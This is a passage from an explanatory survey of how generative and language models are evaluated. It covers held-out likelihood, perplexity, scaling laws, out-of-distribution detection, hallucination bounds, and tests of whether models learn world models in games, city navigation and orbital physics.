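A generative model produces new examples, such as images or passages of text. Sensitivity and specificity don't apply to it directly, because a generated picture of a dog isn't a classification that can be right or wrong. But many generative models assign a probability to every output they could produce, and held-out likelihood scores that whole distribution without labels or a threshold. Its expected value is highest when the model's distribution matches the one the data come from.

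Theis, van den Oord and Bethge (2015), in *A note on the evaluation of generative models*, explain that the negative log-likelihood, in bits, is also the average size to which a code based on the model could losslessly compress the data. A CIFAR-10 photograph has 3,072 colour values of 8 bits each, or 24,576 bits. Compressed using a model whose log-loss is 3.464 bits per value, it would take up about 10,600 bits.

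### Why developers track the loss

The held-out loss of a language model falls smoothly as developers make the model larger and train it on more text. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, give the usual formula, known as a scaling law. For a model with $P$ parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and $D$ tokens of training text, the loss is

$$L(P, D) = E + \frac{A}{P^{a}} + \frac{B}{D^{b}}$$

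Here $E$ is the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and data. If $a$ is 0.3, for example, using ten times as many parameters halves the second term. Developers estimate the constants from small models, then use the formula to forecast the loss of a large one before training it. Training compute is proportional to $P \times D$, so they can also work out how to divide a compute budget between a bigger model and more text.

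These forecasts can be wrong. A study from 2020 concluded that parameters should grow much faster than data, and developers who followed it trained their models on too little text. A study from 2022 concluded that the two should grow at the same rate. Lourie and colleagues argue that many failures with small models come from poorly chosen training settings, such as the learning rate. They fitted scaling laws to models with 4 to 34 million parameters and tested the forecasts on one with 268 million. When they tried only 4 combinations of settings at each size, they could not see a law. With 64 combinations they could see one, but it was imprecise, and it became accurate only with 256.

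### Good likelihood, bad samples

A generative model can have an excellent likelihood and still produce almost nothing but noise. Theis and colleagues demonstrate this with an argument that they credit to van den Oord and Dambre. Take an excellent image model $p$ and a noise generator $q$, and combine them:

$$m(x) = 0.01\,p(x) + 0.99\,q(x)$$

To produce an image, the mixture uses the noise generator 99% of the time, so 99% of its samples are noise. But $0.99\,q(x)$ can't be negative, so for any image $x$,

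$$\ln m(x) \;\ge\; \ln\left(0.01\,p(x)\right) = \ln p(x) - \ln 100$$

The mixture's log-likelihood is therefore at most $\ln 100$, or about 4.6 nats, lower than the original model's on each image, whatever the image's size. The model with a log-loss of 3.464 bits per value has a total loss of about 7,400 nats per photograph, so mixing it with noise would raise its loss by at most 0.06%, to 3.466 bits per value. This increase would go unnoticed, because differences between real image models can run to thousands of nats.

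With text, the penalty for noise depends on whether it replaces whole documents or individual tokens. If a language model writes whole documents of gibberish 99% of the time, its loss on a real document of 1,000 tokens rises by at most 0.0046 nats per token. If it instead draws each token from noise 99% of the time, the loss can rise by 4.6 nats per token, multiplying the perplexity by 100. Low perplexity is therefore good evidence against random errors scattered through the text, but weak evidence against a rare error that ruins everything after it.

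Conversely, a model can produce excellent samples and have a very low likelihood. Theis and colleagues describe one that stores its training images and returns them with imperceptible noise. It assigns almost no probability to any image it hasn't stored. Suppose the noise has a standard deviation of one brightness level out of 256, and the closest stored image to a new photograph differs from it by 30 levels in each colour value. The loss is then about $30^2/2 = 450$ nats per value, compared with 5.5 for a model that assigns equal probability to all 256 levels.

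Someone could also mix 1% of the excellent model with 99% of the memorising one. The mixture would have an excellent likelihood and realistic samples, even though 99% of its samples were copies of training images. Comparing each sample with the nearest training image doesn't reliably detect these copies. In Theis and colleagues' tests, shifting an image by two pixels could change which training image was nearest.

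The likelihood doesn't detect the noise in the model's samples because it averages over real data. It measures how well the model covers real images, so it is closer to sensitivity than to precision, which is the share of flagged cases that are real. For a generative model, the counterpart of precision is the share of its samples that are realistic. *How Faithful is your Synthetic Data?* (2021) restates the noise argument and proposes metrics for evaluating each sample individually.

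A model that is bad at producing images may still be good at other tasks. Suppose both parts of the mixture can also label an image. Given a particular image $x$, the mixture's answer gives the excellent model a weight of

$$\alpha = \frac{1}{1 + 99\,q(x)/p(x)}$$

If the excellent model's log-likelihood for the image is 20 nats higher than the noise generator's, $\alpha$ is above 0.9999997. The mixture therefore labels real photographs almost exactly as well as the excellent model alone. Theis and colleagues conclude that developers should evaluate a generative model on the task they want it for.

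These mixtures are artificial, and real models trained in similar ways may behave better. Theis and colleagues cite an experiment in which models with higher likelihoods also produced images that fooled people more often, though it used small image patches and only models trained for likelihood. However, *Information Theoretic Learning for Diffusion Models with Warm Start* (2025) reports that image models with better likelihoods often have slightly worse scores on FID, a standard measure of visual realism.

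### Higher likelihood for unfamiliar images

A hospital could try to guard against distribution shift by running a generative model beside its classifier and sending any scan with a low likelihood to a doctor. Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) tested whether this idea works on ordinary image datasets in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* They trained a model called Glow on CIFAR-10, a dataset of photographs of animals and vehicles, and then used it to score photographs of house numbers from another dataset, SVHN.

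| Training data | Loss on new images from the same dataset | Loss on images from the unfamiliar dataset |
|---|---|---|
| Animals and vehicles (CIFAR-10) | 3.464 bits per value | 2.389 (house numbers) |
| Clothing (FashionMNIST) | 2.958 bits per value | 1.833 (handwritten digits) |

In both cases, the unfamiliar images had the lower loss and so the higher likelihood. A filter that rejected images with low likelihoods would have rejected the animals before the house numbers. The researchers found the same pattern in two other types of generative model. Neither averaging five copies of Glow nor stopping the training early helped. A model trained on house numbers, however, did not give animals a higher likelihood than house numbers. Images of a single flat colour had the highest likelihoods, with a loss of 0.589 bits per value.

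Nalisnick and colleagues' explanation is that the house numbers have roughly the same average colour values as CIFAR-10 but vary less around them. In a bell curve, the density is highest in the middle, so data that cluster near the middle get a higher density than the data the curve was fitted to. If a model's log-density is roughly a quadratic curve around a shared mean, the average advantage of the unfamiliar data per colour value is

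$$\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{train}} - \sigma^2_{\text{new}}}{2\,\sigma^2_{\text{model}}}$$

where each $\sigma^2$ is a variance. If the model's variance matches the training data and the new data have half that variance, the advantage is 0.25 nats per value, or 768 nats for a CIFAR-10-sized image. The actual variance of the house numbers is 11% to 21% lower, depending on the colour channel. The account also makes a prediction, which the researchers confirmed: turning down the contrast of images raises their likelihood. Their derivation is approximate and covers only a restricted version of Glow, although the effect itself is broader.

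In a second paper, *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality* (2019), Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues propose a more general account. If a coin lands heads 70% of the time, the most probable single sequence of 100 tosses is all heads, with a log-likelihood of −35.7. But that sequence almost never occurs, because it is only one sequence, while vast numbers of sequences have about 70 heads. These typical sequences each have a log-likelihood of about −61. A run of 100 heads should therefore make people suspicious of the coin, even though that sequence has an unusually high likelihood.

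By the same reasoning, an image model may assign a high density to images of house numbers and still almost never generate one, because such images make up a tiny part of the space of possible images. The second paper therefore proposes a test that flags inputs with unusually high likelihoods as well as unusually low ones. The test detected the unfamiliar data in several of the difficult cases, but it would miss an unfamiliar dataset whose likelihoods happened to match those of the training data. Such a match is plausible, since changing the contrast of an image is enough to change its likelihood.

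The simplicity of the data may also be part of the explanation. *Entropic Issues in Likelihood-Based OOD Detection* (2021) notes that the problem is worst when the unfamiliar data are simpler than the training data. This fits the compression interpretation of likelihood, since a flat grey square is easy to compress whatever the model was trained on. *Deep Generative Models Strike Back!* (2019) recommends comparing these models with plain bell-curve baselines and avoiding several popular designs for detecting unfamiliar data until someone fixes the problem.

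All three accounts are reasons not to use raw likelihood to detect unfamiliar inputs. They are also relevant to how well the model understands its subject. Nalisnick and colleagues suspect that their models captured low-level pixel statistics rather than what the pictures showed.

### A few decisive words

The average loss of a language model gives every token the same weight, but some tokens matter far more than others. Suppose one token in a 1,000-token medical report indicates whether the patient has cancer. If one model gives that token a probability of 0.9 and another gives it 0.1, their losses on the token differ by 2.2 nats, which changes the average by only 0.0022 nats. The second model could offset this by predicting unimportant tokens, such as commas, slightly better.

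*Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (Veličković, Barbero and colleagues, 2026) proves a version of this for transformers, the kind of network behind most language models. The task is to copy a string of 0s and 1s. Under common assumptions about how a transformer encodes position, changing one symbol in a very long input barely changes its outputs. So if the model confidently copies a long string of 0s, it will also produce all 0s when one symbol is a 1. Suppose the string has 1,000 symbols, and the model gives the correct symbol a probability of 0.999 everywhere except at the 1, where it gives 0.001. The copy is wrong, but the average loss is only 0.008 nats. In the limit of certainty and infinite length, the loss of the wrong copy falls to zero. The paper reports the same trend, with more noise, in Google's Gemma 3 4B.

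Averaging isn't the only problem. Suppose a model answers yes-or-no questions with accuracy $a$ and always gives its chosen answer a probability of $c$. Its loss is

$$-a\ln c - (1-a)\ln(1-c)$$

A model with 70% accuracy and 70% confidence has a log loss of 0.61, while one with 80% accuracy and 99% confidence has a log loss of 0.93. Choosing the model with the lower perplexity would therefore select the less accurate one. That suits someone who needs calibrated probabilities, but someone who only reads the answers would be better off with the more accurate model.

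Veličković and colleagues tested how well perplexity tracks accuracy by training a small transformer to detect whether a string contains an odd number of 1s. They saved a copy of the model every 100 training steps. On strings of the lengths used in training (up to 16 symbols), lower loss went with higher accuracy (a correlation of −0.94). On strings of 128 symbols, the correlation was positive, and the most accurate copy had one of the worst perplexities. This is one toy task, chosen because it is hard for transformers, but the result suggests that perplexity is least reliable when conditions change.

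Developers often compress a language model to make it cheaper to run, then use perplexity to check for damage. *Damage Predicts Recovery* (2026) compared several compression methods on financial tasks. Perplexity on Wikipedia text ranked the compressed models correctly for classification tasks but incorrectly for questions that require numbers. One method, Wanda, preserved much of the classification performance but lost most of the numerical performance, and a single perplexity score can't represent both results.

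People also use perplexity to judge individual texts, by having one model score another's output. *On The Effectiveness-Fluency Trade-Off In LLM Conditioning* (2026) examined a handful of such texts and found that a repetitive one had one of the lowest perplexities. Good writing contains some surprises, which raise its perplexity.

### Does a lower loss mean a more capable model?

Developers care about loss mainly because they expect it to predict what a model can do, such as answer questions or write code, and there is good evidence that it often does. Several research groups have found that models with the same loss tend to do equally well on other tasks, even if they differ in size and amount of training. A 2025 study by Mayilvahanan and colleagues, cited by Lourie, Cho and colleagues, found that this also holds across different network designs and ways of splitting text into tokens, as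 long as the training data stay the same.

The condition about training data is important. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) compared models trained on two collections of web text, C4 and RedPajama. When they measured loss on C4, RedPajama looked like the better training data at a given loss for CoQA, a question-answering test. When they measured loss on computer code instead, C4 looked better.

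The same paper re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study to see how well loss predicted performance. At best, performance $y$ follows a simple curve, $y = k\,e^{cx} + b$, where $x$ is the loss, but only 18 of the 46 tasks (39%) fitted such a curve closely. In the others, performance jumped suddenly, got worse as the loss fell, rose and fell again, or showed no clear trend. The pattern could also depend on the experiment. For example, performance on a test of common sense improved smoothly in one study but not in another that used fewer answer choices and differed in other details.

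These results conflict less than they seem to. If performance jumps suddenly at a certain loss, two models with the same loss can still perform equally well, even though nobody could have predicted the jump from smaller models. Mayilvahanan and colleagues' finding also does not cover the comparison between C4 and RedPajama, because that comparison involves different training data.

Language models trained on the same data can reach the same loss and still differ in how well they do on other tasks. Liu and colleagues showed this in *Same Pre-training Loss, Better Downstream* (2022) by training models until their loss had almost stopped falling, then adapting them to other tasks. The models had reached the same loss in different ways, for instance with more training steps or a larger network. Most were small and trained on simplified data, so the result shows that loss can leave out something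 important, but it is less useful as a guide to current systems.

A model with a lower loss can even perform worse after further training. Most developers train a language model on a huge body of text (pretraining) and then fine-tune it on a smaller set of examples of the behaviour they want. In *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* (2025), Springer and colleagues compared versions of OLMo-1B, an openly available model. The version pretrained on 3 trillion tokens had a lower pretraining loss than the version pretrained on 2.3 trillion, but after fine-tuning to follow instructions it did over 2% worse on several standard benchmarks. They argue that long pretraining makes a model's parameters more sensitive to change, so fine-tuning damages more of what the model had learned.

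### When fitting the data well produces falsehoods

Language models sometimes state plausible falsehoods, which researchers call hallucinations. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) argues that a model with a better likelihood won't necessarily have fewer of them, because fitting the distribution of text well can itself make some falsehoods unavoidable, even if everything in the training data is true.

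They start by turning the language model into a classifier of statements. Let $\mathcal{V}$ be the set of valid statements and $\mathcal{E}$ the set of plausible errors. The classifier accepts a statement if the model gives it a probability above $1/|\mathcal{E}|$, and its test consists half of true statements from the training distribution and half of errors chosen at random. Their result connects the classifier's error rate to the share of the model's own output that is false:

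$$\text{false output} \;\ge\; 2 \times \text{classification error} \;-\; \frac{|\mathcal{V}|}{|\mathcal{E}|} \;-\; \delta$$

The proof covers two kinds of classifier mistake. If the classifier accepts a share $f$ of all the errors, each accepted error has a probability above $1/|\mathcal{E}|$, so together they make up at least $f$ of the model's output. If it rejects true statements that make up a share $g$ of real text, and the model is calibrated, about the same share of the model's output falls below the threshold. True statements below the threshold make up at most $|\mathcal{V}|/|\mathcal{E}|$ of the model's output, so the rest of the output below the threshold is false. The classification error is $(f+g)/2$, which gives the factor of 2.

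The last term, $\delta$, measures miscalibration at the threshold, which is the gap between the probability that the model puts on statements above the threshold and how often such statements occur in real text. If there were a gap, shifting probability across the threshold could lower the model's loss, so training for likelihood tends to make $\delta$ small.

Birthdays are a simple example, because no pattern connects a person's name to a date. If someone's birthday is not in the training data, the model maximizes its expected likelihood by giving each date a probability of 1/365. Its loss on the true date is then 5.9 nats, whereas the loss would be infinite if it gave that date no probability. When the model then produces a date for that person, it is wrong 364 times out of 365.

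To estimate how much of this to expect, Kalai and colleagues use a method from Alan Turing. The share of observations that occur exactly once in a sample estimates the probability that the next observation will be something new. If 20% of the birthday facts in the training data appear only once, a model that matches the distribution should state false birthdays about 20% of the time. The exact guarantee is weaker. With $N$ training examples, a share $s$ of facts that appear once and 364 wrong dates per person, the false share is, with 99% probability, at least

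$$s - \frac{2}{364} - \frac{35 + 6\ln N}{\sqrt{N}} - \delta$$

For $s = 0.2$ and $\delta = 0$, this gives 7.7% with a million examples and 18% with a hundred million.

An earlier version of this argument, Kalai and Vempala's *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023), didn't allow for prompts or for answers such as "I don't know". It relies mainly on the assumption that unseen facts follow no pattern. Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, explain that this framework treats every statement missing from the training data as equally likely to be true. They prove that, under this assumption, a model that says anything new will very probably hallucinate, whether or not it is calibrated. The assumption is plausible for birthdays but not for arithmetic. The sum of two long numbers may appear nowhere in the training data, yet a model that has learned to add can give it correctly.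 The 2025 inequality allows for this, since a model that separates true sums from false ones has a low classification error, which makes the minimum rate of falsehoods implied by the inequality low or zero.

Some other assumptions make the result conservative. Real training data contain errors, which models can repeat, and a fact can usually be stated in many ways. Kalai and colleagues expect both to cause more hallucinations.

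The result does not make hallucinations inevitable in finished products. A program that looks up answers in a database and otherwise replies "I don't know" never hallucinates, but it is a very poor model of human text. Developers could fine-tune a language model to say "I don't know" more often, accepting a worse likelihood in exchange for fewer falsehoods. Kalai and colleagues argue that benchmarks discourage this. Of ten popular benchmarks they examined, nine mark each answer right or wrong, so a guess can gain a point but "I don't know" never does. They propose stating a confidence level $t$ in the instructions and deducting $t/(1-t)$ points for a wrong answer. With $t = 0.9$, a wrong answer loses 9 points, so answering raises a model's expected score only if it is more than 90% likely to be right.

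Models also make errors for reasons other than missing facts. When asked how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", the language model DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 in ten separate trials, although the answer doesn't depend on any rare fact. DeepSeek-R1, which writes out its reasoning first, counted correctly. *Hallucination as Commitment Failure* (2026) examined models fine-tuned to follow instructions and found that in 16% to 47% of their hallucinations, the model produced a wrong answer despite assigning substantial probability to the correct one. That share rose with model size.

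## Does accurate prediction show that a model has learned how its subject works?

A model that predicts almost perfectly on a test set may still have learned very few of its subject's rules. If it predicted correctly in every possible situation, it would, in one precise sense, have learned them. "Understanding" here refers to how well the model understands its subject, not how well people understand the model.

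Researchers usually ask whether a system has learned a world model, meaning the states and rules that generate the data, or some internal equivalent of them. In chess, the states are the possible positions, and the rules determine which moves are legal. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) notes that people still use the term in many ways, and that a world model doesn't have to capture every aspect of an environment. Anyone testing for a world model therefore has to specify which states and rules the system should have learned.

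### When prediction is enough

In simple worlds, predicting perfectly is equivalent to knowing the rules. Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) prove this in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* for worlds with a finite number of states, where every move is either illegal or leads to one definite next state. Many board games fit this description, as does driving through a city if the state is the current intersection plus the destination and the moves are compass directions.

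Let $m(a \mid s)$ be the probability that a model gives to move $a$ after a sequence of moves $s$. The model predicts next moves exactly if, for every legal sequence $s$ and every move $a$,

$$m(a \mid s) > 0 \iff a \text{ is legal after } s$$

The model recovers the world if, after every legal sequence, the continuations it could produce, of any length, are exactly the legal ones. By the theorem, this is equivalent to the model being right about every next move after a legal sequence. A continuation is legal only if every move in it is legal, so a model that is right about every move is also right about every continuation. Conversely, a model that is right about all continuations is right about those one move long.

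Held-out likelihood is therefore some evidence that a model has learned the rules. A model with the lowest possible expected log-loss matches the true probabilities, so it meets the condition for every sequence that can occur in the data. If every legal sequence can occur, such a model has recovered the rules. However, real models only come close to the lowest possible loss, and real data often leave out many legal sequences.

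### Legal moves without a board

Vafa and colleagues use a variant of Connect-4 to show that a nearly perfect predictor may have learned little about the game. Two players drop discs into seven columns, each 1,000 discs high, until the board is full. A move is illegal only if its column is already full. A model can therefore predict legal moves almost perfectly while ignoring the board and always giving each column a probability of 1/7.

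A column can hold anywhere from 0 to 1,000 discs, which is 1,001 possibilities, and in all but one of them there is room for another disc. The share of possible boards with no full column is therefore

$$\left(\frac{1000}{1001}\right)^7 \approx 99.3\%$$

On all of these boards, any move the model makes is legal. If the players choose at random among the open columns, the model's log-loss also matches a perfect model's until a column fills up.

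The model does well because very different boards allow the same next move. Suppose the third column has room for 5 more discs on one board and 50 on another. This difference affects which moves are allowed only once someone has dropped five more discs into that column and tries a sixth. The Myhill-Nerode theorem guarantees that some sequence of moves will distinguish any two genuinely different states, but that sequence may be long, so a test of only the next move can miss the difference.

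Vafa and colleagues therefore propose two tests that use longer continuations. The compression test takes two different sequences that lead to the same state, so the same continuations are legal after both. The researchers sample 30 continuations from the model after the first sequence and check whether the model gives every move in them a probability above 1% after the second. If even one continuation fails, the pair scores zero.

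The distinction test uses two different states, a sequence leading to each, and the shortest continuations that are legal from the first state but illegal from the second. Recall is the share of these continuations that the model accepts after the first sequence and rejects after the second. Precision is the share of the model's distinctions that are real. A model needs to do well on both the compression and distinction tests. The Connect-4 model that ignores the board has a perfect compression score because it treats all sequences alike, but its distinction recall is zero.

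### A map of Manhattan

In the same paper's main experiment, the researchers took the start and end points of real taxi rides in Manhattan and turned each pair into a list of compass directions on a map with 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. One training set contained the shortest route for each ride. A second contained routes that would be shortest if street lengths were slightly different, to imitate traffic, and a third contained random walks through the streets. The researchers then trained transformers from scratch to predict the next direction.

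The models were excellent by ordinary standards. They produced valid routes 96% to 99% of the time when given pairs of start and end points that weren't in the training data, and 97% of the routes from the shortest-paths model were the shortest possible. A probe, a simple model trained to identify the current intersection from the transformer's internal activity, was right at least 91% of the time.

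| | Shortest paths | Noisy shortest paths | Random walks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Next turn is legal | about 100% | about 100% | about 100% |
| Probe finds the current intersection | 91% | 92% | 99% |
| Compression precision | 10% | 5% | 50% |
| Distinction precision | 35% | 37% | 99% |
| Distinction recall | 20% | 24% | 100% |
| Valid routes without detours | 99% | 96% | 99% |
| Valid routes with 1% random detours | 69% | 52% | 99% |

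For the last row, the researchers replaced 1% of the model's turns with a random legal turn, always leaving a way to reach the destination. Routes in the shortest-paths data average about 38 turns, so only about a third would contain at least one detour. The shortest-paths model's fall from 99% to 69% therefore suggests it failed on most of those routes. When the researchers replaced three-quarters of the random-walks model's turns, it still produced valid routes 74% of the time.

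The task may explain some of the low scores in the first two columns. A perfect model of shortest routes would give almost no probability to a legal turn that leads away from the destination, so its distinction recall would be low even if it had a complete map. But the task doesn't explain the compression scores, because a model with a map should continue the same way from the same intersection however it got there.

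The compression test is strict, since one bad continuation out of 30 is enough to fail. If every pair of sequences had a 2.3% chance of disagreement per continuation, half the pairs would fail, which would produce the random-walks model's score of 50%. However, the scores changed little when the researchers used a different number of continuations, which suggests that the failing pairs disagreed often. The length of the continuations mattered much more, and the random-walks model scored 100% when the test covered only the next turn.

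The researchers also tried to draw the map implied by the random-walks model's routes. An algorithm started from the real intersections and added a false street only when a route couldn't be explained without one. The resulting map had streets pointing in impossible directions and others that would have needed flyovers. As a check, they added random mistakes to correct routes at the model's error rate. The map from those routes was much closer to the real one, so occasional random mistakes don't explain the model's errors.

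The random-walks model had the most training data, at 91 million routes compared with 2.9 million for the shortest-paths model. But data quantity is probably not the whole explanation, because the noisy-shortest-paths model had 31 million routes and did about as badly as the shortest-paths model. Random walks can include any legal route, which is close to what the theorem requires of the data.

Vafa and colleagues found a similar result for the board game Othello. They tested two existing transformers, one trained on championship games and the other on synthetic games. Both did well on the older tests. The championship model had a compression score of 0% and a distinction recall of 27%, while the synthetic model scored 98% and 100%. With 10% random detours, 5% of the championship model's games were valid, compared with 97% of the synthetic model's. The synthetic model is good evidence that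 a network can learn the rules of a game just by predicting moves. Strong players avoid most legal moves, so championship games contain much less information about what the rules allow.

The paper also tested eight general-purpose language models on puzzles about seating three people, with clues such as "Person A is in seat 1". GPT-4 solved every puzzle when the clues determined the answer. But when two sets of clues allowed the same arrangements, it often gave different answers about whether a further clue was possible, and its compression score was 21%. The other models scored between 8% and 53%. These 2024 results are weak evidence about current systems because the models are long out of date.

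### Predicting orbits without gravity

Scientists learned to predict the planets' motions before they could explain them. Kepler found in the early 1600s that planets move in ellipses, which let him predict their positions very accurately. Newton later explained the ellipses with laws of motion and gravity that also apply to falling objects and the tides. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), Vafa, Chang and colleagues tested whether a transformer trained to predict orbits had learned anything like Newton's laws.

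They introduced a method called the inductive bias probe. A learner's inductive bias is its tendency to extend a few examples in one way and not another, and someone who knows Newton's laws will extend a few observations of a planet differently from someone who doesn't. The probe has four steps:

1. Choose a world model to test for, which assigns a state $\phi(x)$ to each input $x$.
2. Create a small dataset $D$ whose outputs depend only on the state. In Othello, for instance, give each board a random label of 0 or 1.
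3. Fine-tune the model on $D$ and record its predictions $m_D(x)$ for new inputs.
4. Repeat this with many datasets, starting from the original model each time.

When the outputs are 0 or 1, two quantities summarise the results:

$$R = \Pr\left[m_D(x) = m_D(x') \mid \phi(x) = \phi(x')\right]$$

$$D_{\text{diff}} = 1 - \Pr\left[m_D(x) = m_D(x') \mid \phi(x) \ne \phi(x')\right]$$

$R$ is high if inputs in the same state get the same prediction, and $D_{\text{diff}}$ is high if inputs in different states often get different predictions. The researchers rescale both so that 1 is perfect. For orbits, where the outputs are continuous, they compare the model's predictions with those of an "oracle" that receives the true state.

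The orbit model had 109 million parameters and learned from 10 million simulated solar systems. Its predictions of planets' positions explained more than 99.99% of the variation in held-out data. The researchers then fine-tuned it on 100 small datasets that depended only on the state in Newton's theory, which consists of the masses, relative positions and relative velocities. The fine-tuned model often made similar predictions for very different states, and different predictions for states that were nearly the same.

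They then fine-tuned the model to predict the gravitational force on each planet. Given the true force at 1% of the points in our solar system, it predicted the rest poorly. In a larger test with 10,000 solar systems, they used symbolic regression, a search for a formula that fits a set of numbers, to find the law its predictions followed. They did this for five random samples of solar systems, which they called galaxies. Under Newton's law, the force is proportional to $m_1 m_2 / r^2$, where $m_1$ and $m_2$ are the two masses and $r$ is the distance between them.

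| Sample | Recovered formula for the force, up to a constant factor | What the formula depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Galaxy 1 | $\dfrac{1.45 + \sin(1/\sin(r - 0.24))}{m_2 + 1/r}$ | Distance and second mass |
| Galaxy 2 | $\cos(\cos(2.19\,m_1))$ | First mass only |
| Galaxy 3 | $\cos(\sin(0.48/m_1))$ | First mass only |
| Galaxy 4 | $\sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m_1)$ | Distance and first mass |
| Galaxy 5 | $\cos(\cos(e^{m_2}))$ | Second mass only |

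Three of the five formulas don't contain the distance $r$. Symbolic regression returns some formula for almost any set of numbers, so these formulas are better evidence that the predictions followed no simple law than that the model was using the laws they describe. But the same procedure found the correct law in all five samples when the researchers applied it to the oracle's predictions.

A planet's own mass has almost no effect on its path around a much heavier sun, yet the force on it is proportional to that mass, so the orbits alone may not have taught the model everything it needed. The researchers partly allowed for this by including two true forces from each test system in the fine-tuning data, enough to determine the constant for that system. They also trained a model on pairs of bodies with comparable masses, and the recovered law was still wrong ($F \propto m_1/e^{r}$).

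With Othello, the researchers found evidence that models learn which next moves are legal rather than the full state of the board. The models tended to make similar predictions for different boards that allowed the same next moves. When the researchers fine-tuned a model to reconstruct the board, it often got some discs wrong but still produced a board with the right set of legal moves. As in Connect-4, training a model only to predict the next move does little to make it track anything that prediction doesn't require.

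However, the probe may underestimate what the Othello models had learned. Pretraining on Othello barely changed the transformer's $R$ and lowered its $D_{\text{diff}}$ from 0.84 to 0.62. But on a new task, judging which player had more discs, the pretrained transformer was 96% accurate, compared with 75% for one without pretraining. It had evidently learned something useful about the board from pretraining.

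Vafa and colleagues also ran a small test, using five solar systems, on three commercial language models from 2025: OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each model received a planet's positions at 450 moments, with the force at 10 of them, and had to fill in the missing forces. Most of the results were poor. However, the models weren't told that the numbers were forces, and they could certainly have stated Newton's law if asked. The test therefore measured whether they would recognise that the law applied.

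### Kepler's model and Newton's model

The failure on orbits may come from how the researchers set up the task rather than from learning by prediction. In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) trained transformers on a simpler version of the task and made three changes to the design.

Their first change was to the coordinates. The original model divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and treated every bin as a separate token. Before training, neighbouring bins had no more in common than distant ones, so the model had to learn the geometry of space from the data. Liu and colleagues examined the released model and found that it had learned this only roughly. A linear readout of position from its token representations had an $R^2$ of 0.86, where 1 would be perfect. In experiments on simple waves, the shortfall followed

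$$1 - R^2 \approx 0.52\, D^{-1.15}\, V^{1.33}$$

with $D$ training tokens and $V$ bins. Doubling the number of bins therefore takes about 2.2 times as much data to keep the geometry equally accurate. The researchers avoided the problem by giving the model the coordinates as ordinary numbers.

That created a new problem. Small errors built up as the model fed its predictions back in, and the predicted planet would fall into the sun or fly away. The second change fixed this by adding random noise to the past positions during training, so the model learned to cope with imperfect inputs. With the best noise level, models that used ordinary numbers predicted orbits better than models that used bins.

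The third change concerned how many past positions the model could use. Under Newton's laws, the next position follows approximately from the last two:

$$\vec{r}_{t+1} \approx 2\vec{r}_t - \vec{r}_{t-1} - \frac{GM}{\lVert \vec{r}_t \rVert^3}\,\vec{r}_t\,\Delta t^2$$

The first two terms continue the planet's motion in a straight line, and the last is the pull of the sun. A model given only two positions has to calculate something like that pull, but a model given 100 can instead work out the ellipse the planet is following and continue along it.

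| | Sees 2 positions | Sees 100 positions |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of reading out the force ($R^2$) | 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| Accuracy of reading out the shape of the ellipse ($R^2$) | about 0.9 | 0.998 |
| Error in predicting the orbit | Higher | Lower |

The same kind of network, trained on the same orbits, therefore represented orbital motion in Newton's way or Kepler's depending on one design choice. The last row shows that the model with the best score is not necessarily the deeper one. The Keplerian model predicted better because an ellipse fitted to many points is less sensitive to noise than a force calculated from two.

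Kepler's model also contains knowledge about orbits, and it may be enough for predicting undisturbed planets. It should do worse if a second star passes by or a spacecraft fires its engine, because the path is then no longer an ellipse. Liu and colleagues speculate that the Newtonian model would carry over better to unfamiliar situations.

Their experiments are also easier than the original because the sun had the same mass in every system, so the force depended only on the planet's position. In the original data the sun's mass varied, and two positions aren't enough to work out how strongly it pulls. The evidence also comes from reading quantities out of the network's internal activity, which shows that the information is present but not that the network would use it for a new task. It is therefore unclear whether the Newtonian model would pass the force test that the original model failed.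 The experiments do show that a transformer with high predictive accuracy can represent forces, and that the original failure is weak evidence about transformers in general.

### When good performance requires a world model

Good performance under a wide enough range of conditions can guarantee that a system has learned how its subject works. *Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) proves such a result for agents, which are systems that choose an action, such as classifying an image, to achieve a goal. An agent's regret is how far its results fall short of the best possible. If its regret is low under a sufficiently large set of changes to the environment, an observer can reconstruct an approximate causal model of that environment from the agent's decisions alone. A causal model specifies what affects what, and so what would happen if someone intervened. The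 reconstruction is exact when regret is zero, and its error grows in proportion to regret when regret is small.

The proof works by looking for the point at which the agent changes its decision. Suppose an agent has to guess whether a patient has a disease, and an observer wants to know the disease's normal probability $p$. The observer tells the agent that, with probability $q$, someone has deliberately infected the patient. The best guess becomes "yes" once

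$$q + (1-q)\,p > \tfrac{1}{2}$$

If the agent switches at $q = 0.375$, $p$ must be 0.2. The observer can work out all the relevant probabilities, and which variables influence which, by intervening in the same way on other variables and on mixtures of them.

A low error on one distribution doesn't guarantee that a model has learned how its subject works. A weather model could have the lowest possible log-loss when predicting rain from barometer readings, yet its training data would fit a world where low readings cause rain just as well as one where they only accompany it. If someone forces the needle down by hand, the chance of rain should return to its usual value, but the held-out score doesn't measure whether the model would predict that. Richens and Everitt point out that, without further assumptions, even complete knowledge of how often features and labels occur together generally doesn't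 determine the direction of cause and effect.

The theorem's main premise is that the agent does well under every mixture of local interventions, which no finite set of stress tests can confirm. These interventions include fixing any variable at any value, shifting it or adding noise to it, even if the agent can't observe that variable. The theorem covers only variables that affect how well the agent does, and only tasks, such as classification, in which the agent's decision doesn't change the environment. Richens and Everitt expect an agent that copes with fewer changes to have still learned part of the causal model, but they don't prove how much.

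A second theorem concerns agents that pursue many goals in one unchanging environment. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, assume an environment with finitely many states, all visible to the agent, in which every state is reachable from every other. Let $P$ be the probability that a certain action in a certain state leads to a certain next state. Suppose the agent can pursue any goal made of up to $n$ steps, and its chance of success is always at least $1-\delta$ times the best possible. Then an observer can work out an estimate $\hat{P}$ from the agent's choices, with

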